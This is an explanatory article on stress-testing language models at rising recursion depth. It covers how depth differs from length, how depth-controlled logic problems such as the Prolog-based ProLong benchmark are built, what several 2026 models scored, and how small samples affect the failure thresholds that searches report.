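# Testing language models beyond known recursion depths: finding failure thresholds and judging what in-range results show

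## Recursion depth and the purpose of a stress test

A recursion-depth stress test measures how many levels of nesting a language model can handle before its answers become unreliable. The evaluator gives the model problems that differ only in depth, starting with shallow ones and adding levels until the model fails or the time and money run out. The idea comes from engineering, where test teams load a structure until it breaks. It is useful for language models because a model that answers correctly at three and five levels may still fail at ten, and no number of further tests at those depths will reveal that.

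### Recursion, depth and length

A procedure is recursive if it solves a problem by applying itself to smaller problems of the same kind, down to some simplest case that it can settle directly. Working out a logical expression with brackets is a standard example. Boolean expressions have only two values, 1 for true and 0 for false. AND gives 1 if both its inputs are 1, OR gives 1 if at least one of them is, and NOT turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. Take this expression:

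((1 AND 0) OR (NOT 0)) AND 1

The value of the whole depends on the large bracket on the left, and the value of the large bracket depends on the two small ones inside it. A lone 1 or 0 is the simplest case and needs no work. So the evaluation has to run from the inside outwards:

1. 1 AND 0 gives 0, and NOT 0 gives 1. This leaves (0 OR 1) AND 1.
2. 0 OR 1 gives 1. This leaves 1 AND 1.
3. 1 AND 1 gives 1, which is the answer.

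The expression has a depth of three because evaluating it took three rounds, and a length of four because it contains four operators. The depth is smaller than the length because the two innermost brackets can be evaluated in the same round, as neither depends on the other's result.

In general, recursion depth is the number of levels at which a procedure works on its own earlier result, and length is the total number of steps. Zhiyuan He (2026), in *Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks*, gives exact formulas for expressions like the one above. A single 1 or 0 has depth 0 and length 0. When an operator joins smaller expressions, the depth of the result is 1 plus the *largest* depth among the parts, while its length is 1 plus the *sum* of their lengths. Two of the paper's examples, rewritten here with brackets, have the same length and different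 depths:

| Expression | Length | Depth | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1 OR 1) AND (1 AND 0) | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 OR ((1 AND 0) AND 1) | 3 | 3 | 1 |

In the upper expression the two brackets can go side by side. In the lower one every operator has to wait for the one inside it. (Someone in a hurry could skip the waiting, since 1 OR anything is 1. Shortcuts of this kind are a nuisance to anyone who designs such tests.)

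Depth and length are not fully independent. If every operator takes at most two inputs, an expression of depth d contains between d and 2^d − 1 operators, so an expression with five levels can have anywhere from 5 to 31. An evaluator who keeps adding levels must eventually add length too, and then has to work out which one caused the errors. In one of He's experiments, a small GPT-2 model was trained on expressions with at most five operators and then tested on longer and deeper ones. Its accuracy fell steadily with depth (an average correlation of −0.92) but was only loosely related to length (−0.21). This was one small model on one task, but an evaluator who recorded only length would have missed most of the pattern in its errors.

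### Three places where depth occurs

Nested brackets, clauses inside clauses, and function calls inside function calls are all examples of depth in the problem. This depth is the same no matter who solves the problem or how.

Depth can also be a property of the network. A language model is a neural network whose layers transform an internal state, a large array of numbers, one after another. In most models the state goes through each layer once, but a looped model sends it through the same block of layers several times. In *Looped Transformers*, Le, Doan and colleagues (2026) write one pass as h_{r+1} = F(h_r), where h_r is the state after r passes and F is the block, with the same parameters every time. After R passes through a block of L layers, the state has gone through R × L layers, so using a 12-layer block twice gives 24 layers of computation.

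Some looped models can make more passes in use than they made in training. As Le and colleagues point out, better results with more passes demonstrate depth extrapolation, meaning success at depths greater than those used in training, only if the extra passes go beyond the training depths. Huginn, one of the models in their survey, was trained with a varying number of passes, so an evaluator who runs it for more passes than usual may still be within its training range.

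The last place recursion can occur is in a program built around the model. In a self-calling system, a language model hands parts of its task to new instances of itself. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes how a new instance works on a subproblem in its own text window and returns only the answer to the instance that called it. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, built such a system for very long prompts, with a maximum depth set between 0 and 3. At 0 the model can call nothing, at 1 it can call ordinary language models, and above 1 it can call instances that make further calls. Because these settings are only maximums, a system allowed to go three levels down may stop at one.

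The three depths can vary independently. An evaluator can give an ordinary model a problem with ten levels of brackets in a single call, with no repeated passes or self-calls. One of the tasks that Zhang and colleagues used, finding a particular phrase or number in a mass of unrelated text, has no nesting, yet the system may call itself repeatedly on pieces of the text. The claim that a model "works at depth three" therefore means little unless it specifies which depth.

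### How written steps turn depth into length

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. As Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) explain in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, the model runs through its layers once to produce a token, then runs through them again with that token added to the prompt. The number of layers is the same for every token, which limits how many sequential steps the model can perform between one token and the next. A longer prompt adds parallel computation but doesn't raise this limit. In an ordinary transformer, the network design behind most language models, the only way to gain depth, meaning more sequential steps, is to write a token and read it back in. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) base their theory on this point in *Ceiling of a Task*.

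A model that must answer the expression above with a single token has to complete all three rounds in one pass through its layers. If it may write out its working, it can write "1 AND 0 = 0" and later read the 0 instead of calculating it again. The four operators become four short, easy lines, and ten operators nested one inside another become ten lines, so a deeper problem takes a longer output.

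*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) formalizes this idea. With T written steps, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of size T can solve. A Boolean circuit is a set of connected logical operators, and its size is roughly the number of operators, so the expression above corresponds to a circuit of size four. The theorem guarantees that a suitable network exists, but not that training will find it. Experiments suggest that training sometimes does. The small transformers in *Ceiling of a Task* learned to multiply long chains of elements from a finite group, where each product depends on the one before. Models that wrote down the running product solved chains of every length tested, up to 128 elements, but their scores dropped to the level of guessing once the researchers erased the written steps.

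This theory doesn't establish the limit for a real model. A fixed number of layers can still do a lot of computation. For one pass through the layers, Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the maximum at 4,490 consecutive elementary operations in the smallest Gemma 3 model they examined and 11,662 in the largest. Those are upper bounds on arithmetic steps, and they can't be converted into a number of brackets the model can handle. Finding a given model's limit requires testing it, and the result will depend on whether the model may write out its steps and how many tokens it may use.

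### What engineers mean by a stress test

A stress test can check that something works under the loads it will meet, or it can find the load that breaks it. In 2019 NASA and Boeing did both with a test version of the Space Launch System rocket's hydrogen tank. They first ran 37 tests that simulated the stresses of liftoff and flight. According to NASA, the tank showed no cracks or buckling, and the tests qualified the design for flight. Those tests did not show how much more the tank could take, so on 5 December engineers deliberately pushed it past its design limits, as Clarksville Online (2019) reported. Over five hours it withstood more than 260% of the expected flight loads before it buckled and ruptured. NASA reported that the buckling began where Boeing's analysts had predicted, and within 3% of the load they had predicted.

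Software testers draw a similar line between load testing and stress testing. In the standard definitions, which the testing company imbus publishes, *load testing* covers a system's behaviour under low, typical and peak anticipated use. *Stress testing* covers its behaviour at or beyond its specified limits, or with less memory or fewer servers than normal.

A test can also go past the normal limit without being designed to find the breaking point. Under US federal regulations for large helicopters (eCFR), a manufacturer can prove a structure's strength by holding it at its ultimate load, normally 1.5 times the highest load expected in service, for at least three seconds. A structure that passes might break at 1.6 times the highest service load or at three times, and the manufacturer does not have to find out which. Many evaluations of language models similarly stop at a depth that seemed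 demanding when it was chosen, before the model fails.

A breaking point also does not measure everyday reliability. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a study of testing for US defence equipment, describes tests that subject a component to extreme heat and vibration to expose its weaknesses. The results are not meant for assessing reliability, because the tests are short and their extreme stresses cause failures that would be unlikely in normal use. For assessing reliability, the study describes a demonstration test, which runs a number of units under normal conditions for a set time and compares the outcome with a target. Likewise, an evaluator who knows that a model fails at depth twelve still does not know how often it fails at depth three.

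Unlike the tank, which broke once, a model may fail one problem at depth eight and solve the next, so the evaluator sees a falling success rate rather than a single failure. The failure threshold is therefore the depth at which success falls below a stated level under stated conditions, such as below 80% on Boolean expressions with no written steps. The threshold may move if the level or the conditions change. The tested range is the set of depths at which someone has measured the model. It may be wider or narrower than the range of depths in the training data, which outsiders cannot see for most commercial models.

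Testing a model in this way involves finding where it fails and, if it has not failed yet, deciding what one may conclude. Finding the failure point requires deeper problems and enough of them. Drawing conclusions without a failure is harder, because more measurements of the same kind do not settle the question. NASA's engineers had calculations that predicted the break to within 3%, which gave them grounds for trusting the same calculations elsewhere. Good scores alone provide no such grounds, and accuracy can fall abruptly on longer problems. In *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026), a small looped model worked through series of swaps, making one pass for each swap. It got 90.6% of the answers exactly right on series of 11 to 19 swaps, which were already longer than those in its training, but 4.6% on series of 20 to 40.

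## Building test problems whose depth can be raised

A depth sweep, in which only depth rises from one test to the next, needs many problems at every depth, and existing collections rarely have them. GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school arithmetic problems, has about 1,300 test items, and *GSM-∞* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found only 26 that take exactly eight operations to solve. Evaluators therefore write a generator, a program that makes new problems and stores the answer to each. It is hard to make a generator raise depth without also making the problems harder in other ways, and a poorly designed one can produce scores that fall smoothly for reasons that have little to do with depth.

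### What the generator has to control

Everything except depth should stay the same from one level to the next, including the wording. Juran, Kachler and Sileo (2026), in *Certify What You Plant*, audited eight datasets of reasoning problems and found that one, FLD×2, breaks this rule. Its longer proofs more often rely on a general statement, and most of its general statements use "some" or "something" where a reader would expect "every". Among problems of the same stated length, gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, scored 20 to 40 percentage points lower on those with such a statement. A plot of accuracy against depth on this dataset would therefore mix the effects of extra steps and odd phrasing.

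Wording can matter even more than that. Mystery Blocksworld is a reworded copy of a well-known block-stacking puzzle, and Juran and colleagues confirmed that the two versions have identical structure. Language models older than OpenAI's o1 solved up to 62.6% of the original and under 5% of the copy.

One remedy is to remove familiar words at every depth. *Diagnosing CFG Interpretation in LLMs* (Li, Chen and Yu, 2026) describes RoboGrid, a generator that builds small robot programs from nested loops and conditions and can replace a keyword such as "loop" with a made-up token. The model then has to follow the grammar in the prompt instead of relying on what it learned about Python. RoboGrid's depth setting, which runs from 2 to 20, only sets a maximum. At each level the generator may pick a plain action and stop, so a program made at setting 20 can be much shallower. An evaluator who wants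 exact depths has to force at least one branch to the full depth, or measure the depth of each finished problem and sort by the result.

A problem should also require the depth on its label. Many generators choose a proof of the desired length, build the problem from its premises and report that length as the difficulty, although the same premises may allow a shorter proof. Juran and colleagues counted the steps that appear in every possible proof. Problems labelled depth five had an average of 4.74 such steps in ProofWriter, an older dataset, but only 2.08 in FLD×2. The count depends on which rules of inference the solver may use. Suppose a implies b, b implies c, and so on up to f. A solver that can only apply one implication at a time must take the same five steps to get from a to f. A solver that may also merge neighbouring implications has 42 different five-step routes, and no single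 step occurs in all of them.

The usual way to prevent shortcuts is to build the problem backwards. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the conclusion, adds premises that would prove it, then adds premises that would prove those, using a new predicate (a property or relation, such as "is a mammal") each time. Since no predicate appears in two places, each conclusion has only one derivation. Building backwards also fixes the correct answer in advance, though it is still sensible to check the finished problems with a solver. Puzzles with several valid solutions need more care. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), a generator of 44 kinds of puzzle, lists all the solutions and accepts any of them.

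### Balanced answers and fresh problems

To interpret a low score, an evaluator has to know what guessing would score. If each depth has equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, guessing scores 50% on average. Wang and colleagues instead use multiple choice, with one provable conclusion and others whose proofs are each broken at one randomly chosen premise. With four choices, guessing scores 25% on average. If the correct answer never varies, a model that always gives it scores the same as one that solves every problem.

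Having equal numbers of each answer doesn't help if a surface feature gives the answer away. In ProofWriter's test set, 96% of the statements that contradict the premises contain a negation, against 7% of those that follow from them. Juran and colleagues calculated that guessing from the negation alone would be right 94.5% of the time on these two kinds of problem. Other cues arise even when the designer makes no mistake. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) points out that the more rules a problem contains, the more likely any given statement is to be provable from them. In one of its random samples, "provable" was the better guess for every problem with more than 40 rules.

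Models can also score well by recalling memorised answers, and the standard defence is to generate fresh problems. BeyondBench draws each task from more than 10^15 possible problems. If a training corpus held a uniform sample of 10^12 of them, a newly generated problem would have less than a one in 1,000 chance of being in it. The benchmark uses 1,000 problems per task variation for most models, so about one at most would be a repeat, which could change the score by 0.1 percentage points. Popular puzzles appear repeatedly in real corpora, which raises the risk, but a practical check was reassuring. Access to web search raised GPT-5's scores by 16 to 17 points on three published mathematics tests, but by only 1.5 points on BeyondBench's hardest suite.

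There are far fewer distinct problems at shallow depths. There are 10 Boolean expressions of depth one built from AND, OR and NOT, 290 of depth two, about 182,000 of depth three and more than 10^21 of depth five. A model could have seen every shallow problem in training, so a perfect score at depth one is weak evidence of ability. This matters less in a stress test, because the failures it is meant to find usually occur at greater depths.

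A model can learn patterns peculiar to a problem generator even when every test problem is new. Srivastava and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on 66,000 new BeyondBench problems and then tested it on others. Its score rose from 36% to 57%. They regard this as genuine learning of algorithms, which the benchmark is meant to measure. Experiments by Zhang, Li and colleagues give reason to doubt that. They used two generators, each able to produce every problem in the same limited space of logic problems, and trained BERT, an early language model, on problems from one of them. At depth six, BERT scored 95.5% on new problems from that generator but 57.3% on problems from the other, because it had learned patterns peculiar to the first. An evaluator who suspects that a model has trained on similar material can run the same test with a second generator and see whether the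 score drops.

### How ProLong builds a logic problem

*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, October 2026) presents ProLong, a benchmark that meets most of these requirements with a short algorithm. Each problem is a program of facts and rules written in the language Prolog. A model reads the program and decides whether a final statement, the query, can be proved from it.

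The program below has the same structure as the paper's example, with readable names in place of symbols such as p and o1. In it, ":-" means "if", a comma means "and", and capital letters are variables.

```
can_borrow(X, Y) :- lends_to(Y, X), member(X).
lends_to(X, Y)   :- open(X), trusted(Y).
trusted(X)       :- known(X).
known(X)         :- registered(X).
member(ana).
open(hill).
registered(ana).
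```

The query is can_borrow(ana, hill): can Ana borrow from the Hill library? To build this program, the generator starts with the query and a target depth of four, and works down:

1. It replaces the names in the query with variables, which gives the head of the first rule, can_borrow(X, Y). It then draws a random number of conditions, here two, and invents an unused predicate for each. For Ana and Hill, the conditions are lends_to(hill, ana) and member(ana).
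2. It gives one condition a remaining depth of three, so that at least one branch reaches the full depth. The other gets a random depth from zero to three. Here member(ana) gets zero, which makes it a plain fact.
3. It treats lends_to(hill, ana) as a new query with a target depth of three and repeats the procedure. This produces the fact open(hill) and the condition trusted(ana), which has two levels to go.
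4. Two more rounds lead from trusted(ana) to known(ana) and then to registered(ana), which has no depth left and becomes a fact.

A solver works the same way. It searches for a rule that would prove the query, then for rules that would prove that rule's conditions, and so on through four rules until it reaches facts.

The generator must also produce a query that fails. It picks another pair, say Ben and the Lake library, and copies the facts for them: member(ben), open(lake) and registered(ben). Then it replaces the name in one of these facts, chosen at random. If registered(ben) becomes registered(lake), can_borrow(ben, lake) can no longer be proved, and a solver has to follow four rules to find out. The generator adds these facts to the program, shuffles all the lines, and uses the same program for both queries. Every program therefore has one "provable" and one "unprovable" answer, and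 the number of rules can't be used to tell which is which.

The failing queries measure depth less exactly. If the altered fact had been member(ben), the proof would have broken at the first rule. The failing queries also needed fewer steps in SWI-Prolog, an ordinary Prolog interpreter that the team used to check every answer. At the greatest depth, the median trace was 16,812 steps for provable queries and about 6,180 for failing ones.

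"Depth" in ProLong means proof depth, the number of rules on the longest path from the query to a fact. Solving a problem is recursive, because proving a statement means proving its conditions in the same way. The rules themselves are not recursive, because no predicate is defined in terms of itself, directly or through other rules, so each extra level has to be written out as a new rule. By contrast, the recursive rule "X is an ancestor of Y if X is a parent of Y, or a parent of an ancestor of Y" takes one line, and a family record covering fifty generations could require a solver to apply it fifty times. Similarly, the expressions in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* nest at most three levels deep on the page, but some of the functions in them call themselves and can go much deeper when they run. ProLong's results therefore concern long proofs and do not show how a model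 would handle a short definition that keeps calling itself.

### What the models scored

The team generated 100 programs at every even depth from 0 to 22, which gives 200 queries per depth and 2,400 in all. They tested eight models released between February and April 2026: GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.7 from Anthropic, and the open-weight models DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and three versions of Qwen. All could write out their reasoning, with an output budget of 82,000 tokens for the Qwen models and 64,000 for the others.

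Every model was close to perfect on the shallowest problems, but beyond depth 10 most approached the chance level of 50%. Claude Opus 4.7 kept up with GPT-5.5 up to depth 12, but its accuracy fell sharply between 14 and 16 and was near chance at 22. GPT-5.5 did best, with high accuracy up to depth 16 and 67% at depth 20, which is poor but, with 200 queries, clearly better than chance. If it solved some of the depth-20 problems and guessed the rest, it solved about a third. *Reasoning Models Lose their Way with Long Deduction*, an earlier abstract by the same team, reported that all the models fell to chance, so the later figure is the one to use. SWI-Prolog solved even the largest programs in about half a second.

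As depth increased, most of the models answered "unprovable" more and more often rather than guessing at random, although half the queries were provable at every depth. In an extreme case, DeepSeek-V4-Pro at depth 22 wrongly rejected 97 of the 100 provable queries and correctly rejected 91 of the 100 unprovable ones. Its overall accuracy was 47%, close to chance, but it would have scored 91% on a test made up only of unprovable queries. The older Qwen3.5 models failed differently, often using up their output budget before answering, which is a limit of the test conditions as much as of the models.

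An "unprovable" answer can also be right for the wrong reason. Because it is known which fact the generator altered, Al-Negheimish and colleagues could check whether the models had found it. GPT-5.5 gave 84 correct "unprovable" answers at depth 22 and named the missing fact in 34 of them (40.5%). In 21 cases it said a different fact was missing, although that fact was in the program or could be proved from it. The remaining 29 explanations were vague or absent. GPT-5.5 itself sorted the explanations, with manual checks on a tenth of the cases, and its figure may be too low because OpenAI releases only a summary of the model's reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's full reasoning was available, but it named the right fact in only 11% of its 91 correct "unprovable" answers.

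Juran and colleagues saw the same tendency in a different test, using generated problems in which every step was necessary. With more reasoning effort allowed, gpt-oss-120b solved 90% of the problems with one to three required steps and 13% of those with thirteen or more. Nearly all its wrong answers were that the premises did not settle the question. In each case the team traced by hand, the supposedly missing premise was in the text. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a smaller relative of the model that failed badly on ProLong, made no mistakes on the same problems, so a limit found with one generator may not hold for problems from another.

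### Separating depth from length

ProLong's main design problem is that its deeper programs are also much longer. A rule usually has two or more conditions, each of which may need rules of its own, so the programs branch as they get deeper. Programs of depth 10 have a median of 95 rules and 2,543 tokens. At depth 22 the medians are about 2,400 rules and 62,071 tokens, so roughly doubling the depth made the text 24 times as long. Across the benchmark, the correlation between depth and context length was 0.97.

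Length can lower scores by itself. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tested this by padding multiple-choice questions to 30,000 tokens with irrelevant text. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, could still repeat 970 of 1,000 questions word for word, but its accuracy on them dropped by 24.2%. In further tests, scores fell even when the padding was blank space. The size of the drop varied a lot, and GPT-4o added numbers as well with 30,000 blank tokens as without them. These models are old, but the experiment shows why we can't simply attribute ProLong's falling curve to depth.

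Al-Negheimish and colleagues fitted a regression to the original data to estimate how much length and depth each change the odds of a correct answer, but it could not reliably separate the two effects. For four of the open-weight models, the coefficient was −1.48 for length and −0.15 for depth, and the second was too small to distinguish from zero. This does not establish that depth hardly matters, because length and depth rose almost perfectly together. There were few cases in which one changed without the other, so small chance variations in the data could determine which one appeared to affect accuracy.

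So the team made a new version in which queries of different depths share one program. The library example shows how. With the text unchanged, can_borrow(ana, hill) has a depth of four, lends_to(hill, ana) three, trusted(ana) two and known(ana) one. They generated 50 programs of depth 10, asked a provable and an unprovable query at each even depth from 0 to 10, and gave all 600 to the same four models. These are the average scores:

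| Proof depth | Accuracy, original | Median tokens, original | Accuracy, shared context | Median tokens, shared context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% | 133 | 85.5% | 2,604 |
| 2 | 99.1% | 197 | 83.3% | 2,604 |
| 4 | 97.8% | 351 | 77.3% | 2,604 |
| 6 | 89.5% | 690 | 76.5% | 2,604 |
| 8 | 84.3% | 1,329 | 74.7% | 2,604 |
| 10 | 69.8% | 2,543 | 68.3% | 2,604 |

The top row shows the effect of length. The models only had to look up a fact, but a long program lowered their scores by 13.6 points. The shared-context column shows the effect of depth. With the amount of text held constant, scores fell another 17 points between depth 0 and depth 10. The two drops total about 31 points, close to the 29-point drop in the original version, where length and depth changed together. At depth 10 the two versions are nearly the same test, and their scores are close.

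In the new data, depth and length were almost uncorrelated (0.0003), and the regression gave coefficients of −0.54 for length and −0.36 for depth, both clearly different from zero. These mean that an increase of one standard deviation in length cuts the odds of a correct answer by about 42%, while an increase of one standard deviation in depth (about 3.4 levels) cuts them by about 30%. The experiment stopped at depth 10 and did not include GPT-5.5 or Claude, so how much of those models' decline at depths of 16 to 22 was due to the size of the programs is still unknown.

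Studies of more natural tasks also find that depth affects performance beyond the effect of length. In *Beyond Context Length*, Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026) analysed 6,550 questions about real documents of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens and found that doubling the reasoning depth was associated with about the same loss in performance as doubling the length. The questions had no preset depth, so the team estimated it by having language models reconstruct the reasoning, and two of the models agreed on the depth in only 65.6% of cases. *ProgramDistill* (2026) compares runs of similar context length on software tasks. From depth 1 to depth 8 on its own scale, scores fell by 58 points in the runs with the shortest contexts and by 32 points in those with the longest.

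Holding the text constant still leaves the number of steps tied to depth. In ProLong's shared programs, a query of depth 10 uses all the rules and a query of depth 2 uses a handful, so the deeper query also takes far more steps. The number of steps may matter in its own right. *CogniLoad* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2025) varied the length of logic puzzles separately from their difficulty and the share of irrelevant statements, and found that length was a dominant constraint on the 22 models tested. Some tests that appear to test nesting measure only length. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) asked models whether strings of up to 500 brackets were properly nested, and graded difficulty by the number of brackets. But a correct string of 500 brackets can be 250 levels deep, or only one level deep if each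 bracket closes as soon as it opens.

An evaluator can separate the effect of depth from the effect of the number of steps by changing the shape of the problem. For example, 31 two-input operators can form a chain 31 levels deep or a balanced tree five levels deep. Both versions take 31 operations and about the same amount of text, so a model that solves the tree but fails on the chain is having trouble with depth.

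## Raising the depth until the model fails

Once a generator can produce problems at any depth, the evaluator has to choose which depths to test, how many problems to set at each, and when to stop. These choices can strongly affect the result. A search can produce a limit for a model that doesn't have one, and two published searches found different counting limits for the same model, one at about 600 items and the other at 2,176.

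### The search as an algorithm

The simplest search climbs until the model fails, then closes in on the failure:

1. Choose a starting depth so shallow that the model should pass.
2. Give the model a fixed number of new problems at that depth and calculate the share it gets right.
3. If the share reaches the pass mark, go deeper, either by a fixed number of levels or by doubling, and return to step 2.
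4. If the share is below the pass mark, stop climbing. The failure threshold is above the last depth passed and no higher than the depth just failed.
5. Test the depth halfway between those two, and keep halving the gap until it is narrow enough.
6. If the model is still passing at the greatest depth the budget allows, record the threshold as "not reached" and state that depth.

The step size determines how many tests are needed. Going up one level at a time takes 128 tests to reach depth 128. Doubling the depth each time (1, 2, 4 and so on) takes eight, but if a model passes at 64 and fails at 128, its threshold could be anywhere from 65 to 128. Halving that range six times narrows it to one level. With 20 problems per test, doubling and then halving uses 280 problems, while the level-by-level search uses 2,560.

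The pass mark depends on what the result is for. With a mark of 50%, the threshold is the depth at which the model is wrong as often as it is right, and with 95%, it is the depth at which the model stops being dependable. The mark has to be well above chance, which rules out 50% for yes-or-no questions.

Halving the gap works well if every test result is correct. Close to the threshold, though, the result is nearly random, and one wrong result confines the rest of the search to the wrong half. A sensible final check is to retest the depths on either side of the reported threshold with a larger set of new problems.

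### What twenty problems can show

In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) tested models at eight levels that doubled from 1 to 128. Most of their tests had 20 problems per level and a pass mark of 95%, so a model needed at least 19 correct answers to pass.

Suppose a model gets all 20 problems right. If its true failure rate is f, the probability of a perfect score on n problems is (1 − f)^n. For n = 20, this probability drops to 5% when f is 13.9%, so a perfect score is reasonably compatible with any failure rate up to about 14%. A shortcut called the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate at about 3/n after n trials without a failure, or 15% for 20 trials. (It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, and that of 1 − f is close to −f when f is small.) Showing that a model fails less than 5% of the time takes about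 60 problems without an error, and showing a rate below 1% takes about 300.

The rule of three only covers perfect scores. For other scores Islam and colleagues report the Wilson interval, a range of true success rates that are compatible with the observed one. If p is the share of correct answers and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the ends of the interval are

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

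A score of 19 out of 20 gives an interval from 76% to 99%, and 20 out of 20 gives 84% to 100%. The more familiar formula, p ± z √(p(1 − p)/n), would give a perfect score an interval of zero width, wrongly implying that 20 problems leave no uncertainty about the model's accuracy.

A search over several levels also gives the model several chances to fail by bad luck. Imagine a model that gets 95% of problems right at every level, however deep, and so has no limit in the tested range. Its chance of scoring 19 or 20 at one level is

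0.95^20 + 20 × 0.05 × 0.95^19 = 0.736

The model therefore falls below the mark at any given level 26% of the time. The chance that it does so at least once in eight levels is 1 − 0.736^8, or about 91%. In 60% of searches it would fail by the third level, and the evaluator would report a breaking point of four steps or fewer even though the model's accuracy never changes.

| True success rate at every level | Chance of passing one level | Chance of falling below the mark somewhere in eight levels |
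|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 13% |
| 98% | 94% | 39% |
| 95% | 74% | 91% |
| 90% | 39% | 99.9% |

The opposite error is also common. A model with a true rate of 90% ought to fail, but it passes any one level 39% of the time.

A more cautious rule would fail a model only when the whole Wilson interval lies below 95%, which with 20 problems means 17 or fewer correct. The chance that the 95% model fails at least one of eight levels would then drop from 91% to 47%, but the chance that the 90% model passes a given level would rise from 39% to 68%. Twenty problems are too few to tell these two models apart, so changing the rule reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Islam and colleagues call their mark a convention rather than a statistically certified cutoff.

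### The Logic Chain Breaking Point

Islam and colleagues tested sixteen open-weight models on their own graphics cards. Seven were instruction-tuned, which they expected to give short, direct answers, and nine were reasoning models, which can write out their working before answering. Each prompt contained some rules, a starting fact and a question to answer with "True", "False" or "Indeterminate". The names in the rules were random and meaningless, and every model received the same problems.

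The benchmark has three phases:

- **Plain chains.** The rules have the form "If A then B. If B then C", the fact is that A holds, and the question is whether the last item is true. The chain has from 1 to 128 steps. Each step depends on the one before, so depth and length are equal.
- **Irrelevant rules.** The chain always has four steps, and the prompt adds between 1 and 128 rules that have nothing to do with it.
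- **Conflicting premises.** The chain has five steps, with 1 to 128 irrelevant rules and a statement that contradicts the chain's second step, such as "C is false". This statement comes before everything else in 20 problems and after it in another 20. The benchmark counts only "Indeterminate" as correct.

Testing of most models stopped at the first level where they scored below 95%. The table gives each model's score on the longest plain chains, the number of irrelevant rules at which its score first fell below that threshold, and its score on the conflicting premises.

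| Model | Plain chain of 128 steps | Irrelevant rules at first failure | Conflicting premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven instruction-tuned models | 100% each | 32 for one, 128 for two, not reached for four | 0%, apart from one correct answer |
| gpt-oss-20b | 100% | not reached | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 85% | 64 | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 70% | 128 | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 95% | 128 | 62.5% |
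| Gemma 4 E2B | 95% | 128 | 67.5% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 100% | not reached | 7.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | not reached | 42.5% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, larger card | 95% | not reached | 47.5% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, smaller card | 100% (3 problems) | not reached | 71.4% (7 problems) |

Islam and colleagues conclude that conflicting premises cause these models far more trouble than the depth of a plain chain. The scores are weaker evidence about depth than they appear, because the right answer to every plain chain, and to every problem with irrelevant rules, is "True". A program that printed "True" without reading the prompt would score 100%, 100% and 0% in the three phases, which is close to what the instruction-tuned models scored. These models were also limited to 128 output tokens, too few to write out a chain of 128 steps. Their perfect scores may reflect deduction or just a tendency to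 answer "True".

A habit of answering "True" can't explain all the results. Three of the instruction-tuned models, including Llama 3.1 8B, made mistakes when there were many irrelevant rules, and a model that always answered "True" would have made none. Most of the reasoning models often answered "Indeterminate" when the premises conflicted, so their scores on plain chains are better evidence of deduction. But the answer to every plain chain they were given was "True". Islam and colleagues acknowledge that the test needs balanced answers. An evaluator could balance them by removing one link from half the chains.

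The scores on conflicting premises are also hard to interpret. In classical logic, contradictory premises entail every statement, so "True" is a defensible answer. The prompt did not tell the models to answer "Indeterminate" when premises conflict, and a model may have noticed the contradiction and still answered the question as asked. The effect of the contradiction's position varied by model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored 90% when the contradiction came last and 55% when it came first, whereas DeepSeek-R1 14B did better with the contradiction first.

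That leaves two models that fell below the mark on plain chains, both at 128 steps. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored 14 out of 20, which is almost certainly a real decline, since a model with a true success rate of 95% would score that low about three times in 10,000. DeepSeek-R1 14B scored 17 out of 20, which is much weaker evidence of a decline. A 95% model would score that low at any one level 7.5% of the time, and one of the three errors was a reply the scoring program could not extract an answer from.

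A model's breaking point also depends on what counts as a failure. Islam and colleagues excluded problems on which a model ran out of output budget or context (the amount of text it can take in), so that hardware limits would not be counted as errors of logic. At 128 steps, gpt-oss-20b ran out of output budget on two problems and got the other 18 right, which gave it a score of 100%. Counting those two as failures would have lowered its score to 90% and made 128 its breaking point. On the smaller card, Phi-4-reasoning-plus had only three valid problems at that length, and getting all three right is compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%. Excluding such cases is reasonable when testing whether a model can do the reasoning, but someone who needs an answer within a fixed budget should count them as failures.

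### Stopping early, and not stopping at all

Early stopping saves money, but it assumes that a model that fails at one level will also fail at all deeper ones. In the Logic Chain test, fourteen of the sixteen models were tested on conflicting premises with just one irrelevant rule, because they scored below the stopping threshold immediately. Islam and colleagues ran the full sweep only for the two largest instruction-tuned models, whose short answers made it inexpensive. Both kept failing: Gemma 3 27B got none of 320 problems right and Mistral Small 3.2 got one, at the highest number of irrelevant rules.

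Researchers who study hearing have long faced a similar problem. They need to find the quietest sound a listener can detect, and to do so without playing thousands of tones. *Transformed Up-Down Methods in Psychoacoustics* (Levitt, 1971) compares their procedures, each of which has a counterpart in depth testing.

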